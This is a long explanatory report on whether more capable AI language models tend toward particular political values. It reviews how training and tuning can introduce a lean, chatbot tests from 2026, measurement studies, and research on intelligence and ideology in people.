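# Whether highly capable AI models tend toward particular political values, and what drives that

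## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text and then produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok run on them. People ask these chatbots about taxes, abortion, immigration and elections, and the answers often favor one side of politics. In a 2026 Washington Post test, most leading chatbots leaned left, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

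Different models can favor different sides. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and governor, and told them to name one candidate. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97% of its answers, while SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*. The two models agreed on a candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

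Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, then switched off web search and reran 30 of the races. OpenAI's model still chose Democrats in 24 races, chose a Republican in one and refused to choose in five. Grok no longer preferred Republicans. It made no choice in 27 races and chose a Democrat in the other three. Parikh concluded that the OpenAI model's preference is "in the weights", the numbers that are set in training and determine a model's answers, and that Grok's came from its search terms and the sources it found. Thirty races is a small sample, though, and UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (pieces of words) of extra text that the researchers could neither see nor remove. That text may have affected the searches, the refusals or both.

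Two leading models can thus give opposite answers for reasons that may have little to do with how capable they are. It is still an open question whether models that know more and reason better tend toward particular political values and, if they do, whether the cause is capability itself or something that came along with it.

### How a model is made, and where politics can get in

A large model starts as a network of billions of weights with random values. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model receives stretches of text from websites, books, forums and news archives, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles and opinions together, because each helps to predict what a writer will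 put next.

If most writers in the training data who began a sentence with "The minimum wage should be" went on to argue for an increase, a well-trained model gives "raised" a high probability as the next word. This can happen without anyone at the company holding that opinion or even knowing about it. Developers also decide which sites to include, what to filter out and which sources to repeat, so a political lean can come from their choices as well as from who writes a lot.

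Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and answers a question only where an answer is the likely continuation. Given the first page of a socialist or a libertarian pamphlet, it will continue in the same vein, so it is awkward to ask what the model itself favors. Researchers can only compare the probabilities it assigns to different continuations.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people (or other models) write example answers and the training program adjusts the weights until the model imitates them. The model can pick up the writers' opinions at this stage, or the habits of an older chatbot if a developer uses its answers as the examples.

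Preference training follows. The model produces two answers to the same question and a rater picks the better one. Since people cannot rate every answer, the developer trains a reward model to stand in for them, a model that gives each answer a score. In the common set-up, training fits the scores r so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds, and the more A's score exceeds B's, the closer the predicted probability that the rater prefers A gets to 100%. The developer then adjusts the assistant's weights so that it tends to give answers that score highly. When the raters are human, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

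Raters' political views can influence the model's at this point, and so can the guidelines that tell raters what counts as harmful or fair, even if those guidelines never mention politics. *How Do AIs' Political Opinions Change As They Get Smarter And Better-Trained?*, an early essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a study by the AI company Anthropic and others in which RLHF for helpfulness made models agree more with both liberal and conservative statements, with a larger increase for liberal ones. A possible explanation, according to the essay, is that raters rewarded nice and helpful answers, and the model learned to answer every question as a nice, helpful person would, including questions no rater had asked it.

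A political lean can also enter after training. A developer can attach hidden instructions to each request or connect the model to a search engine, and both change the answers without changing the weights. The Grok result above may be an example. Such a lean is evidence about the instructions and sources, but only weak evidence about how greater capability affects a model's values.

### What it means for a model to hold a political value

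In the weakest sense, a model holds a political value when it states an opinion. Researchers mostly measure this with forced-choice tests, in which the model must pick from fixed answers such as agree or disagree. A popular one is the Political Compass Test, which uses 62 propositions to score the respondent from −10 to +10 on two axes, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. A single run is unreliable because the score can change with how the test is given. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the test to eight openly available models and sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other details. Changing the language alone often moved a model's score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

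A consistent pattern of choices is better evidence. Debevc and colleagues took each model's most probable answer to every proposition and counted how often it pointed left on the economic axis, or toward the libertarian end of the social one. A model that ignored the content would score 0.50. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the economic score rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model, which has about a billion weights, to 0.71 in the largest. The smallest model's position near the center of the compass therefore reflected answers with no consistent direction rather than moderate views.

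A model can also slant a discussion through the arguments it offers, without stating an opinion. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Bang and colleagues with distinguishing stance (the positions a text takes) from framing (how it expresses the arguments). Measuring slant requires someone to judge the text. In one study that the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, more than 10,000 people in the United States rated the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. They perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived this slant, but Republicans saw a stronger one, so such ratings depend partly on the reader.

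These three things need not go together. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) presents an audit in which Princeton researchers had 167 people put election questions to ChatGPT in their own accounts just after the midterms. Asked whom the user should have voted for, given some priority such as the cost of childcare, ChatGPT named a better match in only 34 of 616 answers, most of which favored Democrats. Yet a model from the same company picked a Democrat nearly every time when it was reached through the interface for software developers and told not to hedge. A commenter on the forum post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes the extreme case, which few people would call neutral, of a model that always sets out both sides' arguments but always chooses the left-wing policy when made to choose.

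"Political lean" will therefore mean a model's consistent tendency to give answers that favor one side of a country's politics, whether or not the model holds any convictions. The blogger Nostalgebraist, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, argued that tests like these measure the "Assistant" character that a language model plays, and that the same model could play characters with quite different views.

The meanings of "left" and "right" vary by country, so this report uses them in the sense of the country under study. *LLMs Will Probably Lean Left Regardless of Who's Right*, from the finance newsletter Capital Gains, points out that "liberal" means moderate left in the United States and something closer to moderate libertarian in Europe. In most English-speaking countries, many conservatives accept public health care, so a model that defends it looks left-wing in Texas but unremarkable in Toronto.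 The zero point of the Political Compass Test, which dates from 2001, also may not match the average voter of any society today.

A model's economic and social views can also shift separately. When Debevc and colleagues instructed their models to play an economically left-wing, socially authoritarian character, the economic answers moved left but the social answers stayed at about chance level. In July 2025, after changes by Grok's developer, Grok's answers on economics and government moved right while some of its answers on social issues, including abortion, moved left, according to a New York Times analysis. The New Republic's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* recounts that analysis. A single left–right score would have combined these opposite shifts.

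### Two explanations and a view between them

The intelligence explanation is the view that greater capability by itself moves a model toward particular political values. In its popular form, those values are progressive. Capital Gains, which does not accept the idea, describes it as the simple and very popular hypothesis that the model is smart enough to find the correct answer, and that the correct answer is the progressive one. The economist Paul Krugman, in *The Road to MechaHitler*, applied to AI the old joke that reality has "a well-known liberal bias", which attributes the lean more to facts than to intelligence. A defender of the intelligence explanation can grant that models learn from text, but would claim that a capable enough model can tell good arguments from bad in whatever it reads, and so arrives at similar values from different training texts.

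According to the training explanation, a model's political values come from its training text and its developer's tuning, whatever its capability. This explanation draws partly on a contrast made by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and quoted in *The technology of liberalism*. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so "reality hits back", as Yudkowsky puts it, but nothing comparable corrects a choice of goals. Most political opinions don't fit neatly on either side of this contrast because they combine factual beliefs with goals. Whether a tariff raises prices is a factual question, which a better-informed model should answer more accurately. How large a price increase is worth accepting to protect a job is not a factual question, or at least not obviously one, and the explanations differ over what determines a model's answers to questions of this second kind.

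People who favor the training explanation disagree about which stage matters. US Vice President JD Vance blames developers, who he thinks will embed a progressive worldview in their models. Meta blamed the text available on the internet in 2025, and Elon Musk has said much the same. Capital Gains suspects that progressives write more of that text. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, points to post-training, arguing that a developer who trains for harmlessness and honesty is already training for values that the left emphasizes. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) finds that post-training also shapes models' preferences between countries, which are not simply inherited from internet text. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, list four overlapping causes: liberal-leaning text, RLHF, the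 dominance of liberal frameworks in academic ethics, and fine-tuning for safety.

A mixed view between the two explanations is that capability only makes a model absorb its data more faithfully. The rise from 0.50 to 0.71 in the Gemma models would fit this view, since a bigger model might more reliably express a lean present in the whole family's training. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models' values, measured as numerical preferences over many outcomes, grow more alike as the models get larger. Its authors suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. Astral Codex Ten had earlier offered a similar interpretation, that smarter models "take to their training faster" but capability has no strong effect of its own, though this relied on a graph that the blog's author thought was mislabeled.

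Greater capability might also reduce a model's political lean. According to the forum post on ChatGPT's bias, training instills moderate left-leaning instincts, and smarter models are getting better at noticing and correcting them. This may be an instance of the mixed view, because developers ask for even-handed answers and a more capable model follows that instruction more exactly.

The explanations are easiest to tell apart when only one factor changes. In the table, "data" covers both pretraining text and post-training material.

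| What changes | Intelligence explanation | Training explanation | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Capability rises, data stay fixed | Values move in one particular direction, whatever the data contain | No systematic movement | The lean already in the data comes out more strongly and consistently |
| (b) Data change, capability stays fixed | Little change | Values follow the data | Values follow the data, most closely in capable models |
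| (c) Different developers build equally capable models | Similar values | Values differ where text and tuning differ | Values differ where text and tuning differ, more sharply at high capability |

If the training data lean left, row (a) can't separate the intelligence explanation from the mixed view, because a model that moves left as it grows fits both. Only data that lean right would separate them. Row (c) has a similar weakness. Developers use much of the same internet text and often train for the same virtues, so agreement between their models is weak evidence that intelligence produced it. Disagreement between equally capable models is stronger evidence against the intelligence explanation, provided it remains when the models are tested without the search engine and the hidden instructions.

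## What chatbots say: the Washington Post test of 2026

### The test and its results

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six models that run popular or politically branded chatbots. According to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), a Hungarian account of the test, researchers wrote the questions and the newspaper based its procedure on an earlier study from Stanford and Dartmouth. The account puts the number of questions at more than two dozen. It was almost certainly 30, because all the reported shares are multiples of one thirtieth, so one answer moves a model's result by about 3.3 percentage points.

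The models had to answer in 30 words, with personalization switched off. A reporter then scored whether each answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the share of answers in each category and notes that the Post checked the answers for consistency.

| Model (developer) | Left only | Right only | Both sides |
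|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (SpaceXAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

The Decoder reports matching figures, except that it describes Arya as giving left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. With 30 answers, 50% against 3% works out to fifteen to one. Either ratio is surprising because Gab, a right-wing social network, markets Arya as a conservative model.

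GPT-5.5's answers supported higher taxes on the wealthy, a single-payer health system, and reversing Citizens United, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that lets companies and unions spend unlimited amounts on campaigning if they act independently of the candidates. Answers from both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's model argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades, according to Gallup. Grok came closest to an even split, with 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones. That gap could easily be due to chance, unlike GPT-5.5's split of 24 to 1.

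At least four of the six models now have successors: OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. The table therefore describes the chatbots of mid-2026 rather than the ones people use today.

### How the set-up shaped the answers

Thirty words is room for about two sentences. A model asked whether the rich should pay more tax can use that space to state a position with one reason, or to mention both sides without explaining either. Gemini's 93% shows that a two-sided answer of that length is possible, but the limit makes one harder to write.

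*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* reports a rerun of the test on two of the models, with the Post's conditions removed one after another. Besides setting a word limit, the Post had told the models to use ninth-grade language, avoid the first person and not give "the essay" a title. The last step dropped questions built around a fringe position and kept only live disputes, in which at least 30% of each party's voters support that party's expected answer.

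| Left-only answers | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Rerun with the Post's instructions | about the same | 38% |
| Without the word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

More than half of GPT-5.5's left-only answers thus depended on instructions that had no political content, and the word limit was not the largest factor. When the rerun's author tested the remaining sentences separately, the ban on an essay title seemed to matter more than the reading level, but the difference was within the margin of error. The word "essay" may suggest writing that argues for one side, though this explanation is a guess.

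Removing the fringe questions corrects a different fault. One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. The scoring counts a plain "no" as left-leaning, although most Republicans would presumably say no as well. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and this helped its score for balance, which many people would find strange. However, a cut-off stricter or looser than 30% would give different figures.

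For the rerun, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rescored the Post's original answers and agreed with the reporter on 178 of 180 labels. The labels were easy to apply, so the use of a single scorer is less of a concern. But they record only which arguments an answer contains, not which side it favors.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rescored the answers from the last row of the table for their overall direction. GPT-5.5 gave arguments from both sides in 81.1% of its answers, but the scorers rated 67.4% of its answers at least somewhat left of center. They rated only 10.5% solidly left. Claude's answers were more even, with 81.1% endorsing neither side, 15.8% center-left and none further left. These ratings call for some caution because the scorers come from the same two companies as the models they scored, though the author also checked samples by hand. On these figures, the Post's count overstates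 how often ChatGPT gives only one side in ordinary use, but a count of two-sided answers would miss most of the lean that remains.

### Whether the answers survive a change of wording

The results of forced-choice tests depend heavily on how the researcher asks. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier studies that had given the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one of the four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 propositions and the list of options without that demand, four models never picked an option, and even the most compliant picked one about three quarters of the time. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, the models argued both sides in 63%, argued one side in 22% and refused to answer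 in only 6%.

They argue that nobody should draw conclusions about a model from a side it takes only when forced. This seems right for claims about what users will see, but less convincing as a reason to ignore forced answers altogether. If forced to choose, a model with no political tendency would pick left about as often as right, so a long run of picks in one direction still needs an explanation.

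However, the models' answers sometimes changed when Röttger and colleagues reworded the opening question in ten ways that kept its meaning, for instance asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when they asked for its "view". It contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a model from the French company Mistral did so on 14. Rewording moved GPT-3.5's position from −1.5 and −1.9 to −3.2 and −4.4 on the test's two scales, where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. That shift is larger than the distance between where the test's website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

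But both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the compass under all ten wordings. A single run of such a test is therefore a poor measure of how far left a model is, though it indicates more reliably which side the model is on.

Later studies have mostly responded by varying the wording and letting the models answer freely. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, a questionnaire social scientists have used for decades. They wrote each statement in three versions: the original, a paraphrase, and a reversal that took the opposite position. They paired each version with ten different openings, which gave 30 prompts per statement. They ran each prompt three times on eleven models and collected 88,110 answers, nearly all in free text. A separate model they had trained for the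 purpose sorted the answers into agreement, disagreement, neutrality and irrelevance.

For each side of politics they then calculated

bias toward a side = share of answers agreeing with its statements − share disagreeing

total bias = (bias toward the right − bias toward the left) / 2

The total runs from −1 (fully left) to +1 (fully right). A model that agrees with 60% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a bias of +0.4 toward the left. If it also agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its bias toward the right is −0.2 and its total is −0.3. A model that agrees with everything gets zero, because its agreement with one side cancels its agreement with the other. Chatbots tend to agree with whatever people put to them, and in a test without reversed statements, that tendency can look like a political leaning.

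No model in the study was clearly on the right. The assistants leaned left, but even the most left-leaning were only in the middle of the left-wing quarter of the plot, and GPT-4 was close to zero. The Political Compass Test exaggerated GPT-3.5's lean compared with the World Values Survey. Loaded statements can also make a model look more right-wing. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse work "should not expect society's support", but it also agreed that government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, so it would look right-wing or left-wing on welfare depending on which statement a researcher used. The study's weaknesses are that its models are old and that Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the answers because the sorting model was not confident enough about them.

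*IssueBench* (2025) comes closer to ordinary use. It takes 3,916 templates for writing-help requests from real conversations between people and chatbots. Combining these with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, gives about 2.49 million prompts. Bias here means a consistent tendency to write for or against something across thousands of requests, so the result doesn't depend on any single wording.

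How researchers add up the answers also matters. When Debevc and colleagues told their models to play a centrist, the answers hardly differed from the models' usual ones, and both sets landed near the middle of the compass. But the usual answers leaned left-libertarian when counted proposition by proposition. Someone who looked only at the position on the compass might miss this lean.

### Readers, parliaments and role-play

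In all the tests so far, a researcher or reporter decides in advance what counts as left. The Post adapted its method from Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, who left that decision to readers. In their study of 24 models, mentioned earlier, respondents compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) counts 180,126 such judgments.

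*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence of a slant, because partisans usually have little reason to complain that an answer favors their own side. Readers perceived a slant four times as large in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Their average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

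Harrison describes how a model by the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolishing the death penalty because executions allow no second chance. Its answer left out victims' families and any deterrent effect, and readers perceived it as left-leaning. As Hall points out, people can agree on the facts about the death penalty and still disagree about which values matter most, so a perceived slant on such a question is hard to dismiss as a reaction to accurate information. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, readers perceived less slant and rated the answers better.

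Perceived slant is a limited measure because, as Hall acknowledges, an accurate answer can still look biased to readers. It also uses the American public as its baseline. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) used parliamentary votes instead. They asked small or older models to vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, and compared the results with how the parties had voted. They removed the motions' introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and kept only the proposed actions.

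In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right ones. Chen and colleagues tried rewording the instruction in Dutch and Norwegian, which changed some individual votes, especially in the smaller models, but did not change the order of the parties. Agreement rates alone cannot rule out the possibility that the models approved most proposals regardless of content, and so agreed most with the parties that vote in favor most often.

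The researchers also placed models and parties on the same map. Political scientists have rated European parties from 0 to 10 on an economic axis from left to right and on a social axis from progressive to traditional. Chen and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts these ratings from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes. On the Dutch map, the models scored about 4 to 6 on the economic axis and 5 to 6 on the social one. Dutch progressive parties score about 1 to 2 on the social axis, so on that axis the models were closer to the Christian democrats than to the greens. The paper's general description of the models as center-left and socially progressive fits Norway better than the Netherlands. Inconsistent voting may partly explain the Dutch result, since random votes would tend to pull a model toward the middle of the map.

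Another experiment kept the text of each motion the same and changed only the party named as its proposer. Support usually fell when that party was right-wing, most strongly in GPT-4o mini. Because the text was the same, better evidence for left-wing policies can't explain the drop.

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tested models in situations where they have to act on their views. They wrote 20 scenarios. In one, about a dispute over surveillance cameras, the model gives its initial reaction, weighs competing loyalties, states what it will not give up, and then accounts for what it sacrificed. Three judge models scored every reply on ten traits, and a weighted sum placed each model between −100 (right) and +100 (left). Seven of the eight models averaged between about +25 and +39. Their scores changed little as the pressure rose, which suggests a fairly stable tendency, at least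 within the role.

These scores can't be taken at face value because zero is not neutral on this scale. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, it scored +15.5. The choice of traits probably explains much of this. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts toward the left and "moral certainty" toward the right, so being careful moves an answer's score to the left. An answer with 18 out of 20 for pragmatism and 5 out of 20 for certainty would gain 12 points from those two traits alone. The seven models lean left by about 9 to 23 points when measured from the balanced answer. The deliberately left-wing answer scored +50.1, almost 35 points to the left of the balanced one.

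Grok was the exception. The paper gives three different overall scores for it in different places (−22.7, −17.84 and −7.81), and the last was not significantly different from zero. The lean also varied by subject. Only GPT clearly supported a minimum wage of $25, while Grok, Claude and one of the two Qwen models opposed it. None of the eight models supported teaching gender theory to elementary school students.

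### What is well established

Most assistants lean left of center, a finding about as well established as any in this field. Readers from both parties in the United States perceive the lean, and comparisons with votes in three European parliaments also support it. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) adds evidence from methods that do not use political questionnaires. Rozado compared models' vocabulary with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, had a model classify their policy recommendations, and measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures. The assistants were closer to the left on each measure and, on average, on three standard political tests. Rozado notes one objection, which applies only to the vocabulary measure: Democrats' favorite phrases, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English.

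The order of the companies is much less certain. In Rozado's ranking of 20 assistants, two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 were among the most left-leaning and Grok was the second least left-leaning. A few months later, readers in the Stanford and Dartmouth study judged Google's models the most neutral and those of xAI, Grok's developer, the second most slanted. The Post then found Gemini the most two-sided and Grok the most willing to give right-leaning answers. The readers had judged DeepSeek neutral, but 70% of its answers in the Post's test were left-only. New model versions explain some of these differences, but the reversal between the first two studies, only months apart, suggests that much of the ranking depends on the method.

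There is no single figure for the size of the lean because each method has its own zero point. In the better-controlled tests, it can fairly be called moderate. Assistants usually favor the center-left when they favor a side at all, and they are far from the extremes. Their answers can also look quite different depending on whether they have to choose. A commenter on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* observed that GPT-5.6 had the most left-wing scores of any current model on the Political Compass Test, while the much older GPT-4o was among the most moderate. According to the post itself, recent models are more even-handed in prose than those of 2024. If both are right, the models have become better at presenting both sides without moving toward the center when they have to choose.

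The models' shared political direction is only weak evidence that intelligence causes it, because their developers use such similar text and tuning. The differences between models are harder to explain by intelligence. Six capable models, tested with the same questions in the same month, gave only the left's arguments in between 7% and 80% of their answers. Capability can't have determined that share, and adding a single instruction to be neutral lowers the slant readers perceive.

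## The argument that intelligence leads to left-leaning values

The wide differences between chatbots in the Post's test are hard to explain by intelligence alone, but they don't refute the intelligence explanation. A defender can reply that greater capability shifts every model to the left, and that developers' choices then hide or exaggerate the shift. That reply is only as plausible as the reasons for expecting capability to have this effect.

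### Two versions of the argument

The argument from people generalizes from human beings to machines:

1. Among people, the more intelligent tend to hold more left-leaning views.
2. Their intelligence causes this, rather than something that merely accompanies it, such as schooling or upbringing.
3. Intelligence has the same effect in machines, including machines more capable than any person.
4. Therefore, models will move left as they become more capable.

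The moral argument starts from the idea that ethics has right answers:

1. Some moral claims are true, and better reasoners are more likely to discover them.
2. An agent that knows a moral truth will act on it.
3. On the questions that divide left and right today, the moral truth is usually closer to the left's position.
4. Therefore, models will move left as they become better reasoners.

The argument from people does not require left-wing views to be correct, since it would work just as well if intelligent people were drawn to a fashionable mistake. The moral argument needs no data about people, and its defenders could grant that clever humans often vote for their own interests. Both arguments are different from the claim that the facts happen to favor the left.

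People often treat the politics of intelligent people as a sign of which politics is right. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, present some of the best evidence that intelligence affects political views, but they warn against this inference because their results show "only what smart people choose to believe".

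### How strong the link is in people

The popular argument often begins with education. Byrne Hobart's newsletter Capital Gains cites figures in which 5% of voters without a high-school education hold consistently liberal views, compared with 12% of those with some college, 24% of college graduates and 31% of those with postgraduate degrees. Hobart doubts that schooling is a good stand-in for intelligence. Universities may also pass on political views to students.

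Tests of cognitive ability are a better measure of intelligence. *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice* (Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2015) pooled 67 samples with 84,017 participants. The average correlation between ability and right-wing attitudes was −0.20, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation was negative in 57 samples and positive in nine.

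Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other. The square of −0.20 is 0.04, so differences in ability account for about 4% of the differences in right-wing attitudes. The other 96% comes from everything else, including measurement error. If both measures follow a bell curve, people with an IQ of 115, higher than about 84% of the population, will on average be at the 42nd percentile for right-wing attitudes. Of two people picked at random, the more intelligent will be the less right-wing about 56% of the time.

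The true figure could be smaller or larger. When Onraet and colleagues adjusted for the possibility that journals had favored striking results, the correlation shrank to −0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. But short and unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. Edwards and colleagues used full IQ tests and longer political questionnaires with families in Minnesota, and found that views were 0.35 standard deviations further left for each additional standard deviation of IQ.

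Hobart also cites a verbal IQ gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation, or 3 points, in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. With a gap that size, the average member of the higher-scoring side scores above about 58% of the lower-scoring side. The survey measures verbal ability with ten vocabulary questions, in which respondents choose the word closest in meaning to a given one. The gap comes to about half a question, judging by the spread of scores when another national survey used the same test.

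A small difference in average intelligence between two groups gives little reason to expect answers as lopsided as GPT-5.5's, even if, as a defender might say, a very capable model should be compared with very intelligent people. A small difference between averages can matter more at the extremes. If two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the higher-scoring group outnumbers the other by about 1.6 to 1 above an IQ of 130, and by a little under 2 to 1 above 145, a level that about one person in 700 reaches. In the Post's test, GPT-5.5 gave 24 left-only answers and one right-only answer, though comparing a ratio of answers with a ratio of people is loose. Hobart makes a similar point with two colleges whose average entrants score 1030 and 1075 on the SAT, the American admissions test. If graduates of the second dominated every profession, nobody would think the difference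 in scores was the whole reason.

### Social views, economic views and parties

Much of the −0.20 correlation depends on what researchers count as right-wing. Onraet and colleagues combined measures of authoritarianism (−0.30), dogmatism (−0.17) and conservatism (−0.13). Conservatism in the ordinary sense had the weakest link, accounting for less than 2% of the variation. The authoritarianism studies supplied only 22% of the participants but 40% of the samples. Because the averaging method gives small samples almost as much weight as large ones, these studies pull the overall figure toward their stronger correlation.

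Authoritarianism scales measure whether people submit to authorities, keep to traditional norms and want to punish those who don't. One statement in the questionnaire Edwards and colleagues used is "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn." A person can disagree with that and still want low taxes and strict immigration rules. The blog Nintil objects that the conservatism in these studies is mostly social conservatism and has little to do with what conservative philosophers mean by the word. Hobart adds that Kim Jong Il of North Korea and Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore were both authoritarian by the standards of their time but had very different ideologies.

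Researchers who lean one way politically can also write slanted survey questions without noticing. Hobart imagines a question on whether government should support hereditary titles that bring exclusive rights to well-paid jobs and subsidies for living on an ancestral estate. Nearly everyone would say no. The questioner then reveals that the title is membership in a dockworkers' union and the estate is a rent-controlled apartment in Manhattan.

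On economic questions, however, more intelligent people tend to be slightly more conservative. Jedinger and Burger (2021), in *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?*, pooled 20 independent samples with 46,426 participants and found a correlation of +0.07 between cognitive ability and economic conservatism, defined as opposition to government intervention in markets and acceptance of inequality. Ability accounts for only half a percent of the variation in economic conservatism. The correlation varied so much between samples that Jedinger and Burger would expect a new study to find anything from −0.16 to +0.29. It was 0.14 in the Scandinavian, British and Turkish samples, but only 0.02 in the American ones, too small to distinguish from zero. More able people gave somewhat more conservative answers about particular policies, but were no more likely to call themselves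 economic conservatives.

In two American samples, more intelligent people leaned left even on economics. Edwards and colleagues found this in Minnesota. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes psychological research, found it too, though IQ correlated about twice as strongly with socially progressive views as with economically progressive ones, and hardly at all with party.

The result can even reverse when researchers sort people by party instead of ideology. Using the same General Social Survey, Carl (2014) found that people who identify as Republicans score about 3 to 5 IQ points higher than those who identify as Democrats, although most of the gap disappears after adjusting for other differences between the groups. Carl attributes the result to the Republican Party's mix of free-market supporters, who score high, and social conservatives, who score lower.

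| Political measure | Source | Correlation with ability (plus means further left) | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low authoritarianism | Onraet and colleagues | +0.30 | 9% |
| Low conservatism | Onraet and colleagues | +0.13 | 1.7% |
| Social views | Clearer Thinking | +0.225 | 5.1% |
| Economic views | Clearer Thinking | +0.108 | 1.2% |
| Economic views | Jedinger and Burger | −0.07 | 0.5% |
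| Being a Democrat | Clearer Thinking | +0.065 | 0.4% |

The relationship between intelligence and political views may not be linear. Kemmelmeier (2008), in *Is There a Relationship Between Political Orientation and Cognitive Ability?*, studied 7,279 students at a selective American university. Some kinds of conservatism were associated with lower verbal ability and others with higher. Students at both political extremes scored above those in the center. If that pattern holds more widely, greater ability is partly associated with having firm views, on either the left or the right.

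The claim that more intelligent people lean left is reasonably accurate for social questions in Western countries but doubtful for economic questions. Whether it holds for politics as a whole depends on the country, the decade and the questionnaire.

### Whether intelligence is the cause

Intelligence could correlate with left-leaning values because some families give their children both good schooling and liberal opinions. Edwards and colleagues tested this by comparing siblings raised together, including 82 pairs of biological siblings, 96 adopted pairs and 35 mixed pairs. The sibling with the higher childhood IQ tended to be further left as an adult. The effect was 0.26 standard deviations per standard deviation of IQ, compared with 0.35 when they ignored family. It was 0.23 when they also accounted for education and income, though the sample was too small to be certain of this figure.

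Edwards and colleagues then used polygenic scores, which estimate a trait from many small genetic differences. Children inherit a random selection of their parents' gene variants, so comparing children while controlling for their parents' scores works rather like a natural experiment. Children with higher scores for cognitive performance were more socially liberal and less authoritarian. The estimated effect on overall politics was 0.54, but the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of the size the researchers expected. Statistically significant estimates from such a study are likely to be too high, as the researchers acknowledge. The genes might also affect politics through some other trait, such as openness to experience.

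Still, this is good evidence that intelligence has some causal effect on the views of people in Minnesota. It is much less clear whether it would have the same effect elsewhere. In both meta-analyses, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. In one of the samples that Onraet and colleagues collected, of 1,946 Swedish men, those with higher ability tended to be more conservative (a correlation of +0.18).

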